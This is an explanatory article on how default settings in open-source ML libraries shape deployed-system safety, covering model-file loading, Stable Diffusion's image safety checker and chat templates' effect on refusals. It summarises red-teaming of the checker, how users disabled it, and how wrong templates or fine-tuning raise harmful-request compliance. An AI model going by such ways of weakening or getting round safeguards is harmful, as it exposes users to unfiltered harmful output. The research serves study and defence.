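# How default settings in open-source machine learning libraries affect the safety of deployed systems

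## How a library's default reaches a deployed system

A machine learning library is a body of shared code for training, loading and running models. A developer who builds a chatbot or an image generator usually installs a library, downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and writes a fairly small program that uses both. The library's functions take many settings, and most calls omit most of them. A default is the value the software uses when the caller doesn't specify one. An explicit setting that replaces the default is called an override.

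In Python, the language of most such libraries, a function's definition can set default values for its arguments. *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries* (Montandon, Silva and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the built-in rounding function, which rounds 3.1415 to 3.14 if the user asks for two decimal places, but to a whole number if the user leaves that argument out, because it defaults to zero. The paper's machine learning example is a classifier in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The classifier accepts 14 arguments and can be used without setting any of them.

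Some defaults, such as rounding, are harmless, but others determine whether a filter inspects a generated image or whether opening a downloaded file can run a stranger's code. Library maintainers and model publishers choose these defaults. Someone else usually owns the finished application or service, called the downstream deployment, and may not know that the settings exist.

### The path of one request

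Suppose a shop runs a help chatbot on an open-weight model. The bottom layer is library code, in this case Transformers, which the company Hugging Face maintains. The second layer is the settings files in the model's repository, the folder that its publisher uploaded to a model hub (a site for publishing and downloading models; Hugging Face runs the best-known one). The third is serving software, which keeps the model in memory and answers requests over a network. The top layer is the shop's own application.

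vLLM is an open-source server of this sort, and its documented defaults show what happens at start-up. It looks first for weights in safetensors, a file format that stores only numerical arrays and metadata, and falls back to PyTorch's older files where a repository has no safetensors version. Those older files rely on pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which can run code when a program opens the file; PyTorch has since tightened the default of torch.load, its function for reading them. Any Python code in the repository stays unexecuted unless the operator switches on an option to trust it. The server also picks up the chat template, a small program shipped with the model that turns a conversation into the text format used in training, and a file called generation_config.json, which holds the publisher's preferred settings for producing text.

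A customer then types a question. The sample program in vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* sends only a model name and a one-word message, and an application written the same way leaves everything else to the layers below. The template puts the markers the model needs around the question and may add a system prompt (instructions that precede the user's first message). The model then computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the sampling parameters control how randomly the software picks one. The text goes back to the shop's application, which may check it before displaying it.

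When several layers supply a value for the same setting, the software normally uses the one closest to the user. Modular's *SamplingParams*, the documentation for a rival serving product, gives the order as a value from the user, then a value set explicitly in the model's generation configuration, then the default in the software's own code. Hugging Face's *Generation* gives the same order for Transformers, except that if the repository lacks a generation_config.json, the library checks the model's general configuration before using its own defaults.

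Suppose the publisher's file sets temperature, which scales the randomness, to 0.6 but doesn't set top-k, the number of most likely tokens the model can sample from. If the shop's request asks for a temperature of 0.2, the server uses 0.2. The request doesn't set top-k either, so the server uses the default in its code, which is 50 in Transformers when sampling is on and no limit in Modular's server. Two services can therefore run identical weights, receive identical requests and still sample differently, though neither developer chose a value for top-k.

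The order has exceptions. A request to vLLM may include its own chat template, but by default the server uses the operator's or the publisher's instead. A limit on new tokens in the publisher's generation_config.json caps every request. The operator can also override individual values from that file or make the server ignore it.

### Where defaults live, and what they protect

Defaults in library code change when the developer upgrades the library, but a model's publisher can also change the defaults in the model's files by editing its repository. Hugging Face's function for loading generation settings reads from the repository's main branch unless the caller names another version, so a fresh download can change a system's behaviour even if the developer has not upgraded the library.

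Documentation templates are a weaker case because they do not change what the software does. A model card, the document that describes a model's uses, limits and evaluation, often starts from a template with ready-made headings. The template can influence what the publisher writes down, and therefore what a deployer learns.

Safety also has two meanings here. Output safety means that a system refrains from producing harmful content, and loading safety means that opening a model file cannot harm the computer. A system can have either one without the other. For example, a model that produces only harmless text may come in a file that runs malicious code. Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, a review of research on safe and secure defaults, makes a related distinction between unsafety, which comes from unintentional mistakes, and insecurity, which involves the possibility of deliberate attack. Loading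 safety is nearly all a matter of security in this sense. Output safety involves both mistakes and attacks, since a chatbot can give a customer dangerous advice by accident or because the customer worked to extract it.

### How far one library reaches

Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), which announced the library's fifth major version on 1 December, reports more than 3 million installations a day, up from 20,000 a day at the time of version 4 five years earlier. Installations totaled over 1.2 billion. Over the same period, the number of compatible checkpoints (saved sets of trained parameters) that the community had contributed to the hub grew from roughly 1,000 to more than 750,000.

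The number of installations is a poor measure of deployments, because automated test systems reinstall packages constantly and a busy public service may need only one copy. The count also misses some of the library's reach, because vLLM and other engines can use Transformers' model definitions. According to Hugging Face, a model added to the library becomes available in those engines immediately. As the top-k example shows, a shared model definition does not include the library's own default values. Both vLLM and Modular's server read the publisher's files, however, so settings in those files can apply where the library's defaults do not.

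### Whether developers keep what they get

Default settings matter largely because developers often don't review them before release. An example from outside machine learning is GitHub's service for automated building and testing, in which a developer writes a workflow, a file that lists the steps to run. By default, every workflow had permission to write to the project's repository, so malicious code in any step could alter the project. Developers could restrict this by adding a permissions field to the file. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and found that about 900, or 0.2%, had the field. Only 62% of those used it to set read-only access.

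The 0.2% figure needs some discounting because of how Koishybayev and colleagues found their repositories. They used traces that automated workflows had left in public activity logs up to July 2021, which favours workflows that act on a repository and so may need write access. The permissions field also appears to have been only months old by then. Still, such a low figure suggests that not every developer had considered the setting. GitHub eventually changed the default, and new organisations began to get read-only access in February 2023, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks' *Third-Party GitHub Actions*.

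Montandon and colleagues measured how much machine learning code depends on defaults that later changed. They identified 77 changed defaults in scikit-learn and searched 194,099 public notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) that used the library. In 35% of them, at least one call relied on one of these defaults by leaving the argument unset. One such change can greatly affect a model's accuracy. A short script that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics reached an accuracy of 0.05 under version 0.21 of scikit-learn and 0.82 under version 0.22 on the same data, because the maintainers had changed how the classifier computes one coefficient by default. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, uses this change as its example of silent degradation. Accuracy rose in the demonstration, so "degradation" doesn't quite fit, but the change is silent in that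 the old code runs without an error.

The 35% measures exposure, not harm. It comes from matching function calls against a list, and a new default value doesn't affect a notebook whose author never upgrades the library. An author may also have thought about an argument and still left it unset.

Model publishers also seem to change little unless a tool does the work for them. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7% of adoptions of the safer Safetensors format came through Hugging Face's automated conversion tool, and that 98.7% of repositories that used the tool kept their old PyTorch files.

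The wording of options also affects which one developers choose. *Deciding on Personalized Ads* (Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which 400 people with app development experience chose between personalised and non-personalised advertising for two hypothetical apps. Six groups saw different descriptions of the options. Labels that contrasted lower with higher user privacy made the non-personalised choice 11.06 times likelier than neutral labels did, a figure best read as an odds ratio because it comes from a logistic model. Labels about restrictions on data processing made it 3.45 times likelier. The other three wordings, including one that presented an explicit trade-off between privacy and revenue, made no significant difference.

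This evidence is about framing rather than strictly about defaults, because the options differed in their wording, not in which one was preselected. It is relevant to libraries because the name of an override can hint at its risk. The vLLM option that permits repository code to run contains the words "trust remote code", so a developer who types them has seen at least a hint of the risk.

None of these studies randomly assigned developers to different defaults, and none examined output safety. Developers' tendency to keep defaults probably extends to settings that cause no visible trouble. This includes most loading-safety settings, since an unsafe file format works normally until someone exploits it. But when a filter blanks out a customer's harmless picture, the developer has a reason to look for a way to turn it off, as happened with the image filter bundled with Stable Diffusion.

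### Secure by default, and the case for leaving policy to the deployer

Security engineers have long dealt with inertia by choosing defaults for the people who will never change them. The idea goes back to 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to base "access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Ruohonen explains that the system starts by granting no access, and the design identifies the conditions that permit it. More generally, whatever a system does before anyone configures it should be safe and secure. Ruohonen adds that recent cybersecurity regulations make secure defaults mandatory.

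The research behind the principle has barely touched AI. Ruohonen reviewed 148 papers, with connected household and industrial devices the leading subject. Just one falls under artificial intelligence, and Ruohonen suspects that one of "tortured phrases", the garbled synonyms that tend to come out of paraphrasing software. (The search covered two publishers' libraries and left out many papers on default values for algorithms, so there may be more elsewhere.)

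vLLM follows the principle in several places. Running repository code is off until the operator turns it on, and so is letting a request read media files from the server's disk. Elsewhere the default is open. The server asks for an access key only if the operator has set one, and the documentation warns that even then the key does not cover every route to the model.

The opposing view is that a general-purpose library should supply mechanisms and leave policy to the deployer. A maintainer cannot know whether the caller is building a homework helper for children or a tool for moderators who need the model to process abuse, and the two need different limits. Strict defaults produce false alarms, and a developer who cannot adjust a safeguard may remove it entirely. A bundled safeguard can also lead a deployer to believe that somebody else has dealt with the problem. Changing a default is also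 disruptive once code depends on it, judging by the scikit-learn figures.

This view assumes that the deployer will make a policy. Mobile advertising is a discouraging precedent. Tahaei and Ramokapane (2022) found that ad networks made developers responsible for complying with privacy regulations, while the developers in the study held the networks responsible. Leaving a safeguard out of a library is also a choice of default, because the output is then unfiltered.

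The argument for secure defaults is much stronger for loading safety than for output safety. Hardly anyone wants a file of weights to run unknown code, and the few who do can ask for it. The maintainers of NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, changed a default that governs pickle data in response to a security flaw. Montandon and colleagues looked at 584,995 notebooks that import NumPy and found only 0.13% exposed to any of the library's five changed defaults, three of which concerned pickle. That is little disruption compared with scikit-learn, where the figure was 35%. "Deny unless permitted" has no obvious equivalent for output safety, since people value a text or image model for handling requests that nobody listed in advance. A library can ship a check and let the application set how strict it is, but a maintainer or publisher who knows nothing about that application still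 has to choose the initial setting.

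## The image safety checker shipped with Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a model that generates images from text descriptions. Stability AI released its weights publicly on 22 August 2022 and pointed developers to diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image-generating models. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the software included by default a "Safety Classifier", which developers usually call the safety checker. This separate classifier inspects each finished image and withholds any it flags.

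Stability AI had announced a limited release of Stable Diffusion for researchers on 10 August. The developers added the safety checker to the code only three days before the public release, as Rando, Paleka and colleagues reported in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). (Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weak points.) The developers had not documented how the checker worked, so Rando and colleagues reconstructed this from the code.

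### How the checker scores an image

In diffusers, a pipeline bundles the components that turn a prompt into a picture. The original Stable Diffusion pipeline includes the image model, an encoder that processes the prompt, and the safety checker. The checker runs last and never receives the prompt, so a harmless request can still trigger it if the resulting picture scores badly.

The checker relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts both images and text into vectors (lists of numbers). OpenAI trained CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The check has four steps:

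1. CLIP converts the finished picture into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. The software compares this vector with three stored "special care" vectors, each with its own threshold. If the picture exceeds any of these thresholds, the rest of the check becomes slightly stricter.
3. The software compares the picture's vector with 17 stored concept vectors, which also have individual thresholds.
4. If the picture exceeds the threshold for even one of the 17 concepts, the software replaces it with a black image.

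The stored vectors come from short English phrases, which the developers ran through CLIP's text encoder in advance. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a picture's vector x and a concept's vector c, it is

cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (|x| |c|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The thresholds for the 17 concepts run from 0.18 to 0.22. In CLIP, even a good caption usually scores far below 1 against its own picture, so these thresholds are not as low as they look.

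The score for concept number i is then

score(i) = cos(x, c(i)) − t(i) + a

where t(i) is that concept's threshold, and a is 0.01 if the picture exceeded a special care threshold and 0 if it didn't. The software rounds each score to three decimal places and blacks out the picture if any score is above zero. This is the rule in the library's code, which Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reproduces. (The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix has the adjustment the wrong way round, though their main text describes it correctly.)

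In an example with invented numbers, a user asks for a picture of a busy public swimming pool. The closest of the 17 concepts has a threshold of 0.19, and the picture's similarity to it is 0.185. The score is 0.185 − 0.19 = −0.005, so the picture passes. If there are children in the pool, and the picture's similarity to one of the special care concepts is 0.205, above its threshold of 0.20, the adjustment raises the score to 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.005. The user then gets a black square, although the picture is still harmless.

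With each image, the pipeline returns a true-or-false flag that an application can use to explain the black square. The library also logs a suggestion to try another prompt or seed (the number that sets the random starting point).

Stability AI said in its announcement that users could readily adjust the classifier's parameters. But the code sets the starting value of *a* as a constant, with a comment that a higher value would block more harmless images. A developer who wanted a slightly looser or stricter checker had to edit the library itself, so for most developers the checker was either on or off. Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, the 2026 documentation for diffusers 0.38.0, still lists no argument for setting the checker's strictness.

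### What it covers

The developers published the 17 concept vectors but not the phrases they were computed from. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases by running long lists of words through CLIP and looking for matching vectors. This took about a minute on a graphics processor that anyone could rent for less than a dollar. They recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and came close on the other two. They later learned that a list of the phrases was already public in a repository belonging to LAION, the organisation that assembled the training images, but nothing linked it to Stable Diffusion.

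All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, and all three special care concepts are depictions of children. The list does not cover violence or gore, and the filter blocked none of the violent images that Rando and colleagues tried to generate, including images of violence against children. It also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited at the time in its image generator, DALL·E. The filter missed some of the sexually explicit images it was meant to block, and users could get around it easily.

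As of September 2022, the checker had no model card. When Rando and colleagues contacted the developers, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the phrases to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues accepted that as a valid reason but thought the disadvantages outweighed it. An application developer who doesn't know that the filter doesn't cover violence has no reason to add a second filter for it. The researchers concluded that the checker was probably unsuitable for applications with high safety standards.

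This kind of misunderstanding appears in teaching material. *Turning off the model safety checker*, a passage from a Packt programming book, describes the checker as screening for both violent and sexual content.

*Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to a model's readme, says that the model is intended to be used with the checker. Someone who looks only at the research literature could miss the checker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed the safety techniques that developers of popular open-weight models report, and its entry for Stable Diffusion 1.x reads "No Mention" in every column. That entry cites a 2021 paper, published a year before the checker existed, so it reflects where the developers documented the checker more than what they shipped.

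### False positives and accuracy

Boykis got a black square instead of a dolphin. In *Is there a way to remove the NSFW filter?*, a discussion on Hugging Face's hub, one user reported NSFW ("not safe for work") warnings on prompts about geometry and fractals, and another reported one on a picture of the sun wearing sunglasses. A third user got the warning with the model's own example prompt, an astronaut riding a horse. In *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a thread on the forum of the teaching organisation fast.ai, the checker flagged an image of a toy cat flying a plane.

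Scores that one participant posted in the hub discussion suggest why this happens. For two images that had passed the checker, all 34 concept scores lay between −0.098 and −0.023, and any score above zero results in a black image. If ordinary pictures often score this close to zero, a slight odd association in CLIP is enough to raise a score above it.

Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, none of them sexually explicit. When they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked nothing. CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump near the "nsfw" concept. A filter like this can therefore treat people unequally even if nobody wrote a rule about them.

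These cases don't give an error rate. People whose images come out fine have no reason to post about it, and a user who sees warnings on almost every prompt may have a faulty installation.

Later studies compared the checker with human judgement more systematically. *UnsafeBench* (2024) measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of unsafe images it catches (1 is perfect). The checker scored 0.833 on real-world images but 0.727 on AI-generated ones, the only kind it inspects in practice. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an open red-teaming exercise for image generators, the checker flagged only 40% of the images people had marked as unsafe.

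For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. The checker matched their final labels on 59.0% of the images, compared with 73.5% for another open classifier and 89.2% for the Moderation API, a hosted service.

The figures are low partly because people who label images as unsafe usually have more than nudity in mind. *Adversarial Nibbler* notes that the checker is likely to miss violence and harmful stereotypes. The 40% also comes from an exercise designed to find failures, so the checker may do better in everyday use. But if a deployer assumes that the default covers "unsafe" images in general, a violent image that the checker misses still gets through, whether the checker misjudged it or was never built to catch it.

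### How users turned it off

Stable Diffusion's documentation listed probing the limitations and biases of generative models as an acceptable use. The person who opened the hub discussion reasonably asked how anyone could do that if the software blacked out images without explanation. Another participant wanted users to be able to set the threshold from the pipeline, but not below a fixed minimum, so that they could loosen the check without removing it.

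Users instead edited the library. Several participants described changing or deleting parts of the installed checker. One mentioned how easy this was but stayed deliberately vague out of respect for the developers' wish to add a safety feature. A user who ran the model on Hugging Face's hosted service complained that they could not edit the files.

From version 0.5.1, diffusers had a supported option for loading the pipeline without the checker. The fast.ai thread *Lesson 9 official topic* announced the option to students the day after that version came out, warning that it was only for experiments and research. The post asked them not to use it in production services, demos or anything else facing the public, which might breach the model's licence. The library also had its own warning for pipelines without a checker.

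There is a good case for giving the safety checker a supported off switch. Without one, developers may patch the installed library, which leaves no trace in the application's own code and is undone by the next upgrade. A supported option is visible to anyone who reviews the application, and the library can attach a warning to it. However, the option also made removing the checker easier and more ordinary. Packt's book teaches removal as a temporary response to false alarms during testing, but the software does not turn the checker back on when testing ends.

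In January 2023, a user opened a request, *Delete safety_checker* (Greattimeloser, 2023), to delete the checker's files from the Stable Diffusion 1.5 repository. This would have changed the default for everyone who downloaded the model from there, but the same account closed the request that day.

Other people never had the checker. Boykis distinguished the version that ran through diffusers from the one that people with enough graphics memory could download and run themselves, and wrote that the second had no safety filter. That is true of the weights, which don't contain the checker, but the developers' own code for running them had gained one just before the public release. A third-party interface that loads the weights with its own code lacks the checker unless somebody adds it.

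Some downstream developers did the opposite and turned a safety check on by default. In May 2024, rickstaa (2024) added one to the program that runs image models in a shared project, so that users would know when it had generated an NSFW image.

Nobody appears to have published a count of deployments that run without the checker, and one would be hard to produce because the model often runs on private computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) provides indirect evidence about misuse, stating that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These include models retrained for the purpose, however, so the finding can't isolate the effect of a missing checker. Someone who intends to make such material would presumably remove any filter that can be removed. A default checker matters much more for well-meaning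 developers who would otherwise ship an application with no filter.

### What the licence requires

Stability AI released the model under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which allows commercial use but restricts what people may do with the model. According to a summary of the main terms on Hugging Face, users may not deliberately produce or share illegal or harmful outputs, and they are accountable for what they generate. Anyone who redistributes the weights or offers the model as a service must also impose the same restrictions and give all users a copy of the licence.

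The summary doesn't mention the safety checker. Under its terms, removing the checker to study the model's biases breaks no rule, but deliberately producing harmful images does, whether or not the checker is on. The fast.ai post was therefore probably right to say only that public use without the filter "might" be a breach. A company that switches the filter off may not intend to produce anything harmful, but it would find it harder to argue that the explicit images were accidental when they were predictable.

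Hugging Face's *Diffusers' Ethical Guidelines* lists both this kind of licence and "encouraging safety in deployment" among its safety mechanisms. Both leave the decision to the deployer, much as the mobile ad networks left privacy to app developers.

### Filtering the training data instead

Rando and colleagues had argued that removing sensitive content from the training data would probably work much better than any output filter. Stability AI did something like this in November 2022 with Stable Diffusion 2.0. It trained the model on a subset of LAION-5B, a large public collection of images and captions, after using LAION's classifier to remove adult content.

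The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that the purpose of removing NSFW images was to protect against child abuse, not to censor sexual images as such. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, wrote that an open model can't contain both children and NSFW content, so one of them had to be removed.

Some community members accused the company of censorship. Members of Unstable Diffusion, a group that makes models for sexual content, planned to raise money for unrestricted models, and one of its moderators compared the new limits to a paintbrush that refuses to draw certain things. Mostaque replied that users could add such content back through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of images), and that no critic had explained why a model should include both kinds of picture. He argued that the base model should start without the content because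 it is easy to add to a trained model but difficult to remove.

Some users were angry because naming an artist such as Greg Rutkowski in a prompt no longer reproduced the artist's style. They suspected that Stability AI had removed those works too, which Mostaque denied. Version 2 interpreted prompts with a different CLIP model, whose training data included fewer artists and celebrities. The protest is therefore an unreliable measure of how many people objected to the safety filtering itself.

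*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compared how much sexual use each version attracted. Searches for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" returned at least 179,345 hits for Stable Diffusion 1.x, only 128 for 2.x, and over 300,000 for Stability AI's later SDXL. These are raw totals, and a model that people use less overall will also produce fewer hits. Anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1, whose weights were already public.

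Direct tests of the model show a smaller effect. On a set of test prompts with sexual themes, about 29% of the images from version 2.0 were inappropriate, compared with 35% for version 1.4. Across all the categories in the test, which included violence and self-harm, the rate was about 40% for both. The other categories stayed the same, as expected, because the filtering had targeted only sexual content. The figures come from automatic classifiers that tend to overcount, but this affects both versions. Version 2 seems to have been much less useful to people who wanted good sexual images, but it could still produce inappropriate ones.

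Filtering the training data has a clear advantage over a checker because no setting can undo it. A user has to find suitable images and retrain the model, or download a model that someone else has retrained. But deployers can't adjust the filtering either, even if their users are medical illustrators or artists who work with nudes. A checker can be loosened for one application without affecting any other.

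As a compromise, Diffusers also offered a separate pipeline, documented in Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, that steers images away from unsafe content as they are generated and doesn't require retraining the model. It has four preset strengths and covers violence and self-harm as well as nudity, which addresses two of the main complaints about the checker. It was never the default for the ordinary model, so developers have to know about it and choose it.

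Stability AI could have used the checker together with the filtered data, but it shipped version 2 without the checker. On 24 November 2022, *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker* (patrickvonplaten, 2022) changed the model's files so that diffusers would not display its warning, probably because a warning about a disabled filter makes little sense for a model that never had one. But a developer who moved an application from version 1 to version 2 lost the output filter without warning.

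With the default reversed, developers who wanted the checker had to add it back themselves, which was not always simple. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a user followed the instructions and the code ran without an error, but the checker returned no result, even on very explicit images. The cause was an old version of diffusers, 0.9.0, and upgrading to 0.13.1 fixed it. Someone from a start-up then asked how much time the checker would add per image, because the company couldn't afford to experiment.

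### What open image models ship with now

The documentation for diffusers 0.38.0 still lists the original safety checker as a component of the Stable Diffusion pipeline, and the example on that page loads Stable Diffusion 1.5. A developer who copies the example in 2026 should get much the same check as one did in 2022.

Most newer models do not include the checker. A reply in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* confirms that the diffusers pipeline for SDXL leaves it out, and includes code for running it separately. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) copies the library's announcements for October 2026, when versions 0.41.0 and 0.42.0 added Qwen-Image 2.1, FLUX.3 Image Klein and Fibo 2.0, among other models. None of the announcements mentions an image filter, though they are detailed enough that the one for FLUX.3 describes a bundled component that expands short prompts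 into full captions. Release notes can leave things out, so this is weaker evidence than a model's own configuration files, but they would probably mention a filter that blacks out users' images by default.

Stability AI now emphasizes earlier stages. In its integrity report for April 2024 to April 2025, it says prevention starts with assessing datasets and with risk assessments before a model's release. The effects of these measures stay in the weights when others deploy the model, but deployers still have to decide how to handle the unsafe images it generates.

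Hosting companies have taken over some of the filtering. Replicate, which runs models for customers, says in *Safety checking* that it turns on a checker for SDXL, Black Forest Labs' Flux models and all fine-tuned versions of them when people use them through its website. The page describes the checker as part of the models, but SDXL's can't have come from the diffusers pipeline. Developers who use the same models through Replicate's API can disable the checker, and the page gives false positives as the reason for allowing this.

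Researchers also still cite the old default as a safeguard. *SCALE* (2026), a paper on training image generators, includes a checklist on which the researchers answered yes to having safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. Their justification was that they ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 through diffusers, whose built-in checker filters "NSFW and otherwise unsafe outputs by default." That overstates what the checker covers. The researchers also released fine-tuned weights, which they describe as inheriting the safety settings of the underlying models. But the checker is not part of the image model's weights, so anyone who runs the new weights with different software has to supply their own filter.

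## Chat templates and refusal behaviour

A chat model usually relies on its training to refuse harmful requests, rather than on a separate safety checker that a user could switch off. It learns to refuse from example conversations written in one text format, which the chat template reproduces when someone uses the model. A wrong template can therefore weaken refusals even though the weights are unchanged.

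### What a template does

All language models, including chat models, continue a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the current guide for Transformers, explains that developers often make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations. They write each conversation as one text, often with control tokens that mark where a message begins and who wrote it. The formats vary a lot. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different control tokens.

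Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), which announced the feature, gives an example conversation in which the user says "Hi there!" and the assistant replies "Nice to meet you!" Before formatting, the conversation is a list of two messages, each with a role ("user" or "assistant") and content. OpenAI's ChatML format turns this list into a single string, in which each message consists of an opening marker, the role, a line break, the content and a closing marker. Another format has no special markers and just labels the messages "User" and "Bot".

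Many templates also add the start of an assistant message when the model is due to answer. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Some templates add more. In an example from Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, the formatted text ends with an empty reasoning block, presumably to make the model answer without reasoning first.

A Transformers repository traditionally stores the template in the configuration file for the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Hugging Face's *Releases* describes a newer arrangement, in which the template has its own file, which overrides the older entry if a repository contains both. GGUF, a single-file format for running models locally, stores the template alongside the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that most templates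 are programs written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and that they run on every request.

### Why the format affects refusals

Using the wrong chat template doesn't cause an error message. The model still produces text, but from input unlike anything in its chat training, and Hugging Face warned in 2023 that the usual result is severe and silent degradation. Even with the right template, software can silently duplicate special tokens if it formats the conversation in one step and tokenizes it in another, as Raschka describes in *why prompt templates matter*.

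Refusal is a learned behaviour, so it can degrade like any other. In training, a harmful request always appears between the same markers, and the refusal always follows the marker that opens the assistant's message. The model may therefore learn to associate refusing with those markers as well as with the content of the request. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar explanation.

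Before doing any training of their own, they also tested three small open-weight models with each model's own chat template and with a plain layout that used the headings "Instruction" and "Response". On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 12.18% of requests in its own template and 35.44% in the plain layout. The rate rose from 17.69% to 33.94% for Qwen 2.5 3B and from 11.56% to 17.75% for Gemma 2 2B. All three models showed smaller increases on a second benchmark, SORRY-Bench.

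The size of the effect depends on the model, and removing parts of the templates revealed no single marker that accounted for it across the three families. The test is also fairly extreme, since a deployer is more likely to use a slightly wrong chat format than none at all. But it shows that a published refusal rate applies to a model together with its template. If a deployment uses another format, the published figure may be too optimistic.

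### The fallback template in Transformers

Before October 2023, Transformers stored chat formats in its own code, with one format for each model class (the code shared by a family of models). All Llama checkpoints got the same formatting, even if a developer had fine-tuned them with a different format. Chat templates let publishers ship the right format with each model, but Hugging Face kept the old formats as default templates so that existing programs would continue to work. According to *Templates for Chat Models*, an older version of Hugging Face's documentation, the library used the class's default template if a model had none.

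Some of these fallbacks were crude. The template for BlenderBot, an early chat model, put only spaces between messages, and Bloom's did not mark who wrote each message. Models without a class-specific template used ChatML, as Hugging Face's *[docs] Remove broken ChatML format link from chat_templating.md* records.

A user whose model had no template therefore got an answer, though possibly a worse one than the model could give. The library also logged a warning. The version of this warning in *Refactor default chat template warnings* describes the fallback as "very error-prone" because developers often train models with a format other than the class default. It also gives version 4.43 as the release that would remove the fallback.

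One version later, Hugging Face's *No more default chat templates* deleted the fallback templates from the code. The release notes for version 4.44.0, copied in NewReleases' *pypi transformers 4.44.0*, list this as a breaking change, with the comment that the templates "should all be on the hub!"

In the forum thread *Chat_template is not set & throwing error*, a user ran a BlenderBot example under Transformers 4.44.2 and got an error instead of formatted text. Reinstalling Transformers and Tokenizers had not fixed it. A reply explained that the fallback templates had "led to various issues" and that models now needed an explicit template. The replier offered to have the sample code replaced with an example for a model that had one.

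The change also affected people who had never called Transformers directly, because vLLM uses the library. antonpolishko reported in *No chat_template is present in tokenizer_config.json* that a model could no longer run with Transformers 4.44 or later. In *run gguf model need template,how to write?*, lonngxiang (2024) got the same error with a GGUF model on 29 August and asked for help writing a template. yaronr asked in *Which chat template?* which one to use and was told to use the original model's.

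That answer is sensible, but the software can't enforce it, because any template that runs will clear the error, whether or not it matches the model's training. The new behaviour is still closer to the fail-safe principle than the old one. When no template is set, the library now stops instead of applying one that may be wrong, and the error alerts the developer that they need to choose one.

Hugging Face staff had tried to reduce the disruption by adding templates to models that lacked them. Rocketknight1 added one to a model's configuration file in *Add chat template now that we're deprecating default templates*. Xenova did the same for another repository in an automated request, *Add default chat template to tokenizer_config.json*, so that the model would work with a new chat widget on the hub. Xenova asked the owner to set a different template if the default was unsuitable.

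Copying the old default template into a model's own files kept the model working, but it could also hide the fact that the template was wrong for that model. The template then looks like the publisher's choice, and the library gives no warning or error about a missing one. Nobody seems to have measured how often the default was wrong or whether it changed refusal rates. The results for Llama and Qwen suggest that a wrong template could have affected refusals in models with safety training, but probably much less in an old model such as BlenderBot.

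### Fine-tuning and the choice of template

A template also affects refusals if a developer uses it to train the model further. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, using models that are now several generations old. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model on GSM8K, a set of harmless grade-school maths problems, and then sent it 400 direct harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as compliance.

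With the plain chat format in both training and testing, compliance rose from 2.75% before fine-tuning to 11.00% after it. Adding a safety prompt, a system prompt that tells the model to be safe, at both stages led to a larger rise, from 0% to 18.08%. When the safety prompt was used only in testing, compliance after fine-tuning was just 1.08%. The model's maths score was only slightly lower, at 30.00% compared with 33.51% when the prompt was used at both stages.

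GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly. It complied with 27.00% of the requests when the safety prompt was used in both fine-tuning and testing, and 4.50% when it was used only in testing. The gap was much smaller when Llama 2 was fine-tuned on medical conversations (3.75% and 1.50%), so the benefit of leaving the prompt out of fine-tuning depends on the training data.

Lyu and colleagues' method, "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", goes against the usual advice to keep the format identical in training and deployment. Their explanation is that any habit of complying that a model learns from harmless examples is most likely to appear in the format in which it was learned, but they said they did not understand the mechanism well.

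Adding refusal examples to the training data also helped, bringing compliance with ordinary harmful requests close to zero. It was less effective against 100 requests that began like a maths problem and ended with a harmful instruction. With refusal examples in the data and the safety prompt in both training and testing, the model complied with 12% of these. Training with the plain chat format and using the safety prompt only in testing reduced this to 4%.

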